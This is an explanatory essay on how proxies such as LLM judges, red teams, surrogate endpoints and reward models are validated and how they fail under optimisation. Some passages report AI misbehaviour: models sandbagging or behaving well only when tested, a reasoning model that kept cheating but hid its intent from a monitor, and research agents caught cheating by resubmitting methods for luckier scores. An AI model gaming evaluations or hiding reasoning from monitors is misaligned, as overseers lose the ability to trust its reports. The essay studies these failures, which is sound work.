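Expert red teams miss weaknesses, as automated attackers do. How many they miss depends on their members' skill, how long they have, and what they can see, such as the model's filters or its internal reasoning. There is very little evidence on how much each factor matters. In Timm and colleagues' tests, the single red-teamer had to spread the attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies and did not tailor them to any model. So the results probably understate what that person could do, and another expert might have done much better or worse.

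With human raters, researchers can average several opinions. With red teams, they should pool the findings, and the overlap between teams gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, including 6 of the first team's 12. If the teams searched independently and all weaknesses were equally easy to find, the second team found about half of all the weaknesses. The total is then about 20, and since the teams found 16 between them, about four remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. But if both teams know the same tricks, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

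### When the proxy may be right

In Timm and colleagues' study, reviewers took a second, blind look at the 84 responses on which the automated scorer and the human labels disagreed. They sided with the scorer in 18 cases, about a fifth. Most validation studies would have counted all 84 disagreements as the scorer's mistakes.

Blind relabelling of this kind takes little effort, but researchers should also apply it to a random sample of agreements. Timm and colleagues' reviewers did not relabel the 516 responses on which the scorer and the first labeller agreed. If they had relabelled 100 of those and reversed three, that rate would imply about 15 cases among the 516 in which both were wrong, nearly as many as the 18 they found. Relabelling is also prone to error, since the disputed cases are probably harder than average.

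In *adjudication*, a more expert reviewer reads both verdicts and the reasons for them. This uses more information, but a good argument for a wrong answer can easily mislead people, as it did Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It seems safer for reviewers to commit to a blind verdict before they read anyone's reasons.

Tests with known answers don't depend on anyone's opinion at the time of the test. Wen and colleagues could measure their evaluators' errors only because the programs had tests and the passages had an answer key, written by three to five people without a time limit. Researchers can also create the known answer themselves, for example by building a known mechanism into a small model and checking whether activation patching finds it, or by adding a known weakness for a red team to discover.

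However, planted cases may differ from real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that searches a model's activations for signs that it is deliberately giving a bad answer. When given one flawed and one sound program from a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, the detector correctly told them apart 99.3% of the time. It did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models.

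### Work that nobody can check

Some work is hard to do but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof written so that a computer can verify each step. Validation is harder when even experts can't judge the work reliably, as with a plan for making a much more capable AI system safe. An LLM judge can score such a plan, but no human verdict is good enough to validate the score.

Researchers can study a smaller version of this problem, often called *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. They choose a task that experts can check but non-experts can't, and give the non-experts an AI assistant. The assistant might criticise an answer, break the task into parts, write tests, or debate another AI. The non-experts reach a verdict without help from the experts, and the researchers use the experts' verdicts only to score the result.

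Suppose non-experts are right 60% of the time alone and 85% with an AI assistant, while experts are right 95% of the time. The assistant has closed 25 of the 35 points between the groups. But if the assistant alone is right 90% of the time, the non-experts would have done better by accepting its verdict. They could also score 85% while catching only one of its ten errors in 100 cases, if they agreed with it on 84 of the 90 it gets right. A useful test therefore reports results separately for cases where the assistant is wrong, and includes some where it argues for the wrong answer as convincingly as it can. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

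Even a very good result leaves the original problem partly unsolved, because experts score the answers and will mark a mistake as correct if they share it with the assistant. Such mistakes may be more common on questions beyond expert ability, and a more capable AI may also be better at defending them. Researchers can repeat the test with progressively less knowledgeable non-experts to see whether the assistance still works as the gap between them and the AI widens. Failure would be a strong warning, while continued success would give some reason to expect the assistance to work for experts facing a more capable AI, though nobody can score that case directly.

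Consistency checks help a little. If an AI gives contradictory answers to two versions of the same question, at least one is wrong, and noticing this takes no expertise. Consistent answers prove much less, since a model can repeat the same mistake. For some work, the reference becomes available later, when a prediction comes true or a design fails, but by then people may already have acted on the proxy.

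## When does agreement carry over to new cases?

Even with a perfect reference, researchers can rely on a validation result in the target setting only if two conditions hold. They can state both conditions exactly but can't fully check them without measuring the reference again.

### The transport condition

Let *S* be the proxy's score, *Y* the reference, and *X* the features that researchers have recorded for each case, such as an output's length or the model that wrote it. The first condition is

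*P*(*Y* | *S*, *X*, target) = *P*(*Y* | *S*, *X*, validation).

The first condition is that, among cases with the same score and features, each reference value is equally common in both settings. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) rely on this assumption in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* to learn a surrogate from existing patient data and use it in a later trial. The second condition, coverage, is that every kind of case in the target setting also appears in the validation set.

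Suppose a judge is right on 95% of short outputs and 70% of long ones. If 90% of the validation set is short, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If only 20% of outputs in the target setting are short, its accuracy there is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, and its error rate is more than three times as high.

Researchers can correct for this without new labels by *reweighting* the validation set. Each output gets a weight equal to its type's share of the target setting divided by its share of the validation set. Short outputs get 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and long ones get 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives a weighted accuracy of 75%. This estimate is noisier because a few long outputs now determine most of it. The noise is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is each output's weight. For 1,000 validation outputs it is 155, so the estimate is roughly as precise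 as one from 155 random outputs from the target setting.

Reweighting fails if the error rates themselves change. If the long outputs in the target setting come from a new chatbot that argues more persuasively, the judge might be right on only half of them. Its true accuracy would then be 59%, but the reweighted figure would still be 75%. Reweighting can also fail if nobody recorded the feature that affects the judge's error rate. And if the validation set had no long outputs, it couldn't be reweighted to match a target setting that includes them.

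A change in the base rate can also break the condition. In the earlier example, a judge's precision fell from 95% to 16% although its error rates stayed the same. In that case, researchers should carry over the error rates and recalculate the rest. They have to decide which relation is likely to stay constant, and they can't determine this from the validation set alone.

Meta's scam project shows how badly an unrepresentative sample can mislead. Experts judged 31.9% of the accounts in the review queue to be scams, but Darmon and colleagues estimated the rate on the whole platform at 3.0% after reweighting. Even that estimate is doubtful, because the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size failed the project's own check. When the researchers corrected one proxy's estimate with the experts' labels without first reweighting them, the estimate fell only from 13.9% to 10.7%, still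 more than three times the reweighted rate.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Developers often want to know whether to release a new version of a product, which is harder to judge than whether one output is good. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when automated scores are enough to make that decision without an A/B test (a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version). In one example, a judge scores whether each reply from a customer-support chatbot solves the customer's problem, while the outcome that matters is whether the customer gets a solution without needing a human or coming back within a week.

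For this decision, the effect of a change on the judge's score must predict its effect on the outcome, across many changes of the same kind. Schultzberg calls this *trial-level surrogacy*. A judge can agree with people on almost every reply and still not meet this requirement. For example, a new version might write more complete replies, which the judge and human raters both prefer, but customers might give up before reading to the end. Ranking very different chatbots correctly is not enough either.

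Prentice's condition, that the treatment carries no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known, does not guarantee this. Schultzberg proves that either property can hold without the other. Let *T* be 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the rest. For the first half of the proof, suppose that in every experiment

*S* = *δT* + noise, *Y* = *bS* + noise.

The new version affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds. It changes the score by *δ* and the outcome by *bδ*. If one coin flip decides whether *δ* is 1 or 2, and another decides whether *bδ* is −1 or 1, a change that raises the score by 2 is just as likely to hurt users as one that raises it by 1. The score is therefore useless for the decision.

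For the other half, suppose that

*S* = *δT* + noise, *Y* = *δT* + separate noise.

Both effects equal *δ*, so the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly. But the score is only a noisy measure of what the new version did. Among users with the same score, knowing which version they had still helps predict their outcome, so Prentice's condition fails.

The first half of the proof works because *b*, the relation between score and outcome, differs between changes to the product. If *b* were constant, the effect on the outcome would always be *b* times the effect on the score. The missing condition is therefore the transport condition, with each change treated as a new setting. The reversal of sign in the proof is extreme but possible. For example, longer replies may please customers who want advice and annoy those who want to reset a password.

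The judge can cause a reversal too, if it is less accurate on one version than on the other, as Mistral Large was with Qwen and Gemma. In Schultzberg's example, the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge has a specificity of 95% for both versions, but its sensitivity is 90% for the old version and 87% for the new one, perhaps because of the new version's style. It passes

- 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55% of the old version's replies, and
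- 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of the new version's.

A real improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a decline of 0.25 points, no matter how many replies the judge scores. If developers know only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Human labels on both versions' replies can narrow this range, but estimating the difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point would take about 2,000 labeled good replies from each version.

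### Learning from past changes

To find out whether scores predict outcomes, developers need a record of past changes for which they measured the effects on both. Noise in the two measurements makes the relation look weaker, as in the attenuation formula, but developers can correct for the noise if they know its size. In Schultzberg's main illustration, effects on the score explain 60% of the variance in effects on the outcome, while an uncorrected analysis would show 24%.

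With a relation this strong, a score improvement of 2.94 percentage points predicts an outcome improvement of 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. There is therefore a 10% chance that the change does not help or does harm. Developers who accept this risk don't need an A/B test to release a change that raises the score by more than 2.94 points or to drop one that lowers it by more than 3.02. But only about 20% of changes can be decided this way. That share would rise to 43% if the score explained 90% of the variance and fall to 3% if it explained 30%.

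Schultzberg used real data on 183 headline changes that Upworthy, a US media site, had tested by showing readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline conveyed what the article offered, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. After correction for noise, effects on the rating explained 2.3% of the variance in effects on clicks. The threshold for using a headline without a test was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule, all 183 changes needed an A/B test.

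This is weak evidence against LLM judges in general, because a headline that explains everything may give readers less reason to click. Noise made up only about 7% of the variance in the measured effects on ratings and 26% of the variance in the measured effects on clicks, so imprecise measurement doesn't explain why what the judge measured had little to do with clicks.

Combining different kinds of change can create a correlation between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits lower both score and outcome by 3 points on average, while model upgrades raise both by 3. Within each group, the effects on score and outcome each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. If the groups are the same size, each variance in the combined data is 1 + 9 = 10 and the covariance is 9, so the score appears to explain 9²/(10 × 10) = 81% of the variance in outcomes. But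 this reflects only the difference between upgrades and edits, so the score is no help in picking the better of two upgrades. Researchers make an extreme form of this mistake when they validate a judge on chatbots of very different quality and then use it to compare two versions of the same chatbot.

A good rule can later fail without anyone noticing. Once developers in the main illustration adopt the rule, they run A/B tests only on changes that score between about −3 and +3 points. They release changes that score higher without measuring their outcomes. If large score improvements stop helping users, the results of the remaining tests may not change. Schultzberg proves that those results are compatible with any rate of harmful releases above the threshold, so no statistical analysis of them can rule out such a failure.

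In a simulation, large score improvements began to harm users partway through. From then on, 31% of untested releases were harmful, above the promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring only the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. Also testing a random 40% of the releases raised the detection rate to 96%. A developer who stops collecting human labels for outputs that a judge has passed can miss failures in the same way.

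### Surrogates across trials

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to use a surrogate in a new trial. They usually compare treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint across many past trials. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) points out that this approach treats the past trials as a random sample from a population of possible trials, so its conclusions apply only to that population. The paper studies antibody levels as a surrogate for protection against COVID-19, using vaccine trials from 2020 and 2021. Good results in those trials might justify using antibodies in a similar trial, but not in one with a different type of vaccine or a new variant of the virus.

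Extending a surrogate too far can lead to the *surrogate paradox*. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it as a case in which a treatment raises the surrogate on average, and raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule it out:

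1. With or without the treatment, patients with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not just its average.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

The drugs in CAST violated the third condition because they killed patients through a mechanism other than the extra heartbeats. Violations of the second condition are easy to overlook. Suppose an old chatbot's answers all score 6 out of 10, and any answer that scores at least 5 is safe to follow. A new version scores 9 on 90% of its answers and 1 on the rest. The average score rises from 6 to 8.2, but the share of safe answers falls from 100% to 90%, even though the scores are accurate and the new version has no hidden side effect. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the full distributions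 of scores, but checking the third condition requires measuring the reference under the new treatment.

Averages can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) describes cases in which a treatment improves everyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate improves everyone's outcome, but the treatment still harms some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a randomised trial can't identify individual effects, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the treatment. AI developers, by contrast, can give the same prompt to both versions of a chatbot and have people rate both answers, which shows directly which prompts got worse answers.

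Researchers sometimes measure both the surrogate and the true outcome in one study, but only the surrogate in a later one. For this case, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) estimates the risk that the true effect in the later study is negative, rather than the size of that effect. This is sensible because a decision to release or withdraw something often depends mainly on whether the effect is positive or negative.

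### Different levels of validation

A proxy can fail on single cases and still predict the effects of changes, or the reverse. The proxymate framework of Darmon and colleagues therefore separates four levels of validation:

| Level | Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Does the validation set resemble the target population? | Reweight it, or collect better labels if the weights are too uneven |
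| Unit | Does the proxy track the reference case by case? | Correct a constant bias or recalibrate; replace a proxy that can't tell cases apart |
| Estimate | Does it give the same overall rate or effect within one setting? | Correct the estimate with reference labels |
| Domain | Does the relation hold across periods, places or experiments? | Adjust for a consistent difference, or widen the margin of error |

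One of Meta's successful proxies was a model that predicted unpaid bills. Unpaid bills took more than 60 days to become clear, so a finance team used the model to estimate immediately how product changes affected them. The predictions for single cases were too noisy to pass the unit-level checks on precision. But across 27 comparisons in 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variance in the effects the team measured later, with a slope of 0.98, and their direction was right in 23 comparisons.

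The team now uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive or negative but not to measure its size, which fits the evidence. When the researchers predicted each comparison from the others, the average error was about twice the typical standard error of the measured effects. The proxy got the direction right in 23 of 27 comparisons, which is compatible with a long-run rate as low as 66%.

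### Accuracy on the line

Some of the strongest evidence that agreement carries over comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on images like those in their training data and on images from other sources. Accuracy on the familiar images was the proxy, and accuracy on the new images was the reference. Although the models ranged from simple classifiers to large neural networks, for most pairs of datasets their results fell almost exactly on a line when one accuracy was plotted against the other.

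| Familiar images | New images | Models | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, a large photo collection | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, small photos of ten kinds of object | The same kinds of object from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |
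| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

Models were often much less accurate on the new images, even though their accuracies on familiar and new images fell along a straight line. The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Researchers therefore need to test several models against reference labels in the new setting to locate the line. They can then predict how another model will do there from its accuracy on familiar images. Without new labels, the evidence supports choosing the model with the higher accuracy on familiar images, but not using that accuracy as an estimate for the new setting.

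The exceptions matter at least as much for safety. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a hospital not in the training data. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently, and some models evidently depended on those details. Accuracy also followed the line less closely for some artificial distortions, such as random noise.

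*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relation can reverse. The researchers coloured images of handwritten digits so that the colour usually gave away the label, made some training labels wrong, and then weakened the link between colour and label in the new test. Models that did better on familiar images tended to do worse on new ones. The ordinary relation returned when the training labels were correct, or when training stopped before the models had fitted every wrong label. So the reversal needed both a misleading feature and models that had fitted the wrong labels.

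Standard tests may make such failures look rarer than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show a line because they leave out harmful changes in misleading features. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched within the new test images and found large, coherent subsets where the line broke down. In a chest X-ray example from MIT EECS's account of this work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their overall average there was high. Searching for subsets with reversed rankings will probably turn up some by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain subsets this large.

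Success on one new test set also doesn't guarantee success on the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. One model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. After the researchers controlled for performance on the familiar test, doing better than expected on one new dataset sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly, depending on the model. Part of this inconsistency is probably noise, because several models were close to guessing on some datasets, but a single unfamiliar test set is still clearly too few to show that success will carry over.

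Researchers can check whether accuracy still follows a line without collecting new labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree usually follows the same line, and when accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement was too high relative to accuracy when the models had learned a misleading feature. Like LLM judges, these models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The check is therefore least reliable for this kind of failure, which is one of the most useful to catch.

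### Evidence that supports carry-over

Any relevant feature that researchers didn't record can make the transport condition fail, and more labels from the same setting won't reveal this. With a single setting, they also can't estimate how much the relation varies between settings. It is better to test the proxy in varied settings, especially ones that differ in ways the target setting might. Darmon and colleagues treat fewer than five settings as too few for a reliable check, and ten or more as usually enough for stable estimates. One or two are not enough, since attribution patching did extremely well on one robot-control model and failed almost completely on another. Even ten successes in ten randomly chosen settings would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

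Researchers should also hold out some models or changes when building the proxy. If they adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with people on four chatbots, its agreement on those four will overstate how well it agrees with people on others. A fifth chatbot gives a fairer test, and it should resemble the target setting. If the judge will score next year's chatbots, researchers can build it on older ones and test it on the newest. For product changes, Schultzberg suggests predicting the outcomes of changes left out of the analysis and checking whether the measured outcomes match the predictions on average, with a slope of one and no constant error. This check can still miss a minority of unusual changes. In one simulation, 20% of changes came from a group with a weaker relation between score and outcome, and 26% of untested releases were harmful instead of at most 10%.

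Knowing why a proxy makes errors helps with cases unlike any researchers have tested. If a judge misses mistakes in long outputs because it overlooks whatever comes late in a text, researchers know to record length, test outputs with late mistakes, and distrust the judge on outputs longer than those tested. They can likewise use the saturation problem in attribution patching to identify which nodes need exact patching. But CAST showed that a plausible explanation is not enough, so researchers should use the explanation to predict where the proxy will fail and then measure the reference in those cases.

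All this evidence becomes much weaker once developers train a policy on the proxy's scores, because training favours cases the proxy overrates.

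## What happens when the proxy is optimised against?

A proxy tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them to control the economy. Some optimisation usually still helps, but how much is too much depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes, and ordinary validation reveals little about what kind they are.

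Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck, so choosing the highest also chooses lucky errors | A developer keeps the best-scoring of 100 answers, and its score overstates its quality |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the usual relation no longer holds | A reward model has learned that detailed answers are better, and the policy starts writing ten pages |
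| Causal | Proxy and true value go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the value | Careful models express doubt more often, so developers train a model to express doubt, which doesn't make it careful |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals manipulates the proxy | An attacker exploits a judge's errors, or a model behaves well only when it recognises a test |

The heart drugs in CAST failed through the causal mechanism. Collecting more ratings per answer reduces the effect of luck in regressional cases but doesn't address the other three mechanisms.

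### Choosing the best of a hundred

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let an answer's true value *V* and the proxy's error *E* be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is *S* = *V* + *E*, with a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 answers has an expected proxy score of 2.51 × √2 = 3.5. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so on average half of any score is real:

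expected *V*, given *S* = *s*, is *s*/2.

The chosen answer therefore has an expected true value of 1.8. Choosing by true value would have achieved 2.5.

With 10,000 answers, the proxy score rises to 5.4 and the true value to 2.7. The proxy score increasingly overstates the true value, but further selection still improves the true value. This is acceptable for a developer who only wants better answers, but one who reports the selected answer's proxy score as its quality will overstate that quality by a factor of two.

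The result is very different if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for large *x*. An answer with a high score *s* then has an expected true value of about 3/*s*. At a score of 30 this is 0.1, whereas with normal errors it would be 15. A very high score most likely comes from a good answer with a positive error when errors are normal, but from an ordinary answer with an enormous error when they are heavy-tailed. As the number of heavy-tailed candidates grows, the highest-scoring one is almost always an ordinary answer of this kind, and the expected true gain shrinks towards zero.

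Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and its original version, doesn't prevent this. Suppose the policy replaces 1% of its answers with ones whose errors exceed 1,000. In the heavy-tailed example, one original answer in a million has such an error, so the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), less than half of what picking the better of two answers produces. The average score still rises by about 10 or more, with no gain in true value. If the errors were normally distributed, such answers would be so rare that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

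Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. Their work is therefore a warning about what a KL penalty can't guarantee, rather than an explanation of failures already seen.

### How much optimisation does a correlation justify?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that uses only the correlation between proxy and true value on the original policy's answers. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation *r* is positive, then

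true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)] / *r*.

Here *χ*² is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared relative change in the probability of each original answer. Large changes to rare answers count heavily. In the example with one answer in a million, *χ*² is about 100, although the KL divergence is only 0.08. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence.

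For best-of-N sampling, *χ*² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1. In the selection example, *r* is 0.71. With four answers, the proxy gain is 1.03 and *χ*² is 1.29, so the true value must rise by at least 0.32. Improvement is guaranteed only up to 12 answers. From 13 onwards, selection could make answers worse on average, even with the same correlation and the same normally distributed scores. With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee ends before 60 answers.

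These are worst cases, and if the errors are normally distributed, selection keeps helping indefinitely. But a developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies, so even a correlation that would look excellent in a validation study isn't enough to justify choosing the best of 100 answers, let alone a long training run.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

To see where optimisation stops helping, researchers would need human ratings at many points along the way, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised answers for each proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

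The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. This decline is *overoptimisation*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score well:

best-of-N sampling: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The researchers fitted *α* and *β* separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, *α* measures how fast optimisation helps at first, and *β* measures how fast the proxy's errors offset that benefit. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under the second, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

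Best-of-N sampling naturally limits how far the proxy is optimised, because its KL divergence from the initial policy is only log N − (N − 1)/N. If the gold score peaked at 100 answers, a developer would need about five million answers per prompt to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since every step can take the policy further from where it began.

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise sooner. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

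The main limitation is that the gold reference was also a model. If it shared an error with the proxies, such as overrating confident answers, exploiting that error would have raised both scores. It may also have misjudged the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. The experiment shows how a proxy's scores diverge from those of the model it imitates, but human judgements could diverge from both earlier in optimisation.

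Later experiments with other references have also found the decline, but not in every case. One of Lai and colleagues' policies collapsed while its reward kept rising, whereas the reward in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed accurate throughout a short run. Some runs may also end before the peak, for example because low reward variance keeps the policy from moving far.

### When the proxy leaves something out

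A proxy can also fail without any noise, because it omits something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* by describing the world as a list of features, such as the clarity and accuracy of an answer. True utility depends on all the features, the proxy depends on only some, and increasing any feature uses up limited resources. They prove that if optimisation settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value.

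If a feature missing from the proxy were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Using those resources on a measured feature would raise the score, so the score could not yet have been at its maximum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative. True utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and resources limit the features to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Let *x* be clarity, which raters can see, and *y* accuracy, which they can't. One possible path is:

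| Step | Clarity | Accuracy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend spare resources on clarity | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up some accuracy for clarity | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Optimising clarity does no harm at first, because it uses spare resources. Once those run out, each gain in clarity reduces accuracy by more than the last.

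Minimising the missing features doesn't necessarily lower true utility, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition, *compactness*, to conclude that it does. Compactness means roughly that the feasible states with at least a given utility don't extend indefinitely in any direction. Neth objects that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if some missing feature can fall far enough. In the example, compactness holds, but starting from 2 and 2 the same optimisation raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also objects that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible level, and proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

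Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum. If this holds, optimising the proxy can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some missing feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. The example meets Actual Balance when it starts from 3 and 3, but not when it starts from 2 and 2.

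These conditions are more plausible, and Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, not precise utilities. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes that the missing features end up at their minimum, and Actual Balance adds only that this is worse than today. Whether it holds in practice depends on which features the proxy omits. An answer with no accuracy is surely worse than a typical answer today, however clear it is, while an answer with no jokes may be fine.

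The theorem also concerns only the end of optimisation, and developers usually stop long before that. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop when true utility starts to fall and then build a better proxy. To do this, developers need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, and they can't learn that from the proxy they are optimising.

### Training on some proxies and holding others back

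Developers can keep a second proxy out of training to use as a test. It isn't obvious that they should, since a good test of honesty might also be a good way to teach it.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a sound model, and a test passes 90% of sound models and 30% of flawed ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is sound after it passes are

odds before the test × (90% / 30%) = 1 × 3,

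which is a probability of 75%. Now suppose developers train on the test, so that all sound models and 90% of flawed ones pass. The test has become almost useless for telling them apart. But if the training also raises the share of sound models to 80%, a model that passes is sound with a probability of 82%, so training on the test was the better choice. If it raises the share only to 60%, the probability is 63%, and they should have held the test back.

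Developers can't easily tell which happened, because the pass rate would be 98% in the first case and 96% in the second. A different test with the original error rates, kept out of training, would pass 78% of models in the first case and 66% in the second. If its errors were independent, passing it would also raise the probability that a model is sound to 93% in the first case and 83% in the second. This is the best argument for training on some proxies and holding others back.

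*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) provides a clear case for keeping a proxy out of training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to read another model's written reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. When they also penalised the reasoning it flagged, heavy training produced a model that still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention, so the penalty damaged the monitor more than it reduced the cheating.

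Developers can also weaken a held-back test by repeating it. If a flawed training method passes 30% of the time, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of at least one pass. Nine failures followed by a pass are therefore mainly evidence against the method.

### Research methods chosen by benchmark

Researchers also optimise proxies when they try many methods and publish the one with the best benchmark score. AI agents can now do this on a much larger scale. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that developed training methods against ten problems, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to injected instructions. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, saw its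 score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again.

The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. All ten also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Petri was the more demanding check. In this audit, one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Nobody used the audit to choose the methods in this part of the study. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every problem and length of conversation, so the gains largely carried over to the audit.

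They survived to very different degrees, though. For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the benchmark ranking:

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

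The winners had closed about 80% of the benchmark gap on both prompt injection and deception. On the audit scale, the prompt injection winner covered 86% of the distance to a perfect score, while the deception winner covered only 28%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the benchmark results would have expected similar success on both problems.

Methods near the middle of the ranking achieved nearly the full gain on the audit. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may be near their limit, or that progress may continue too slowly to detect. Luck probably also contributes, because the winning score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these involved resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

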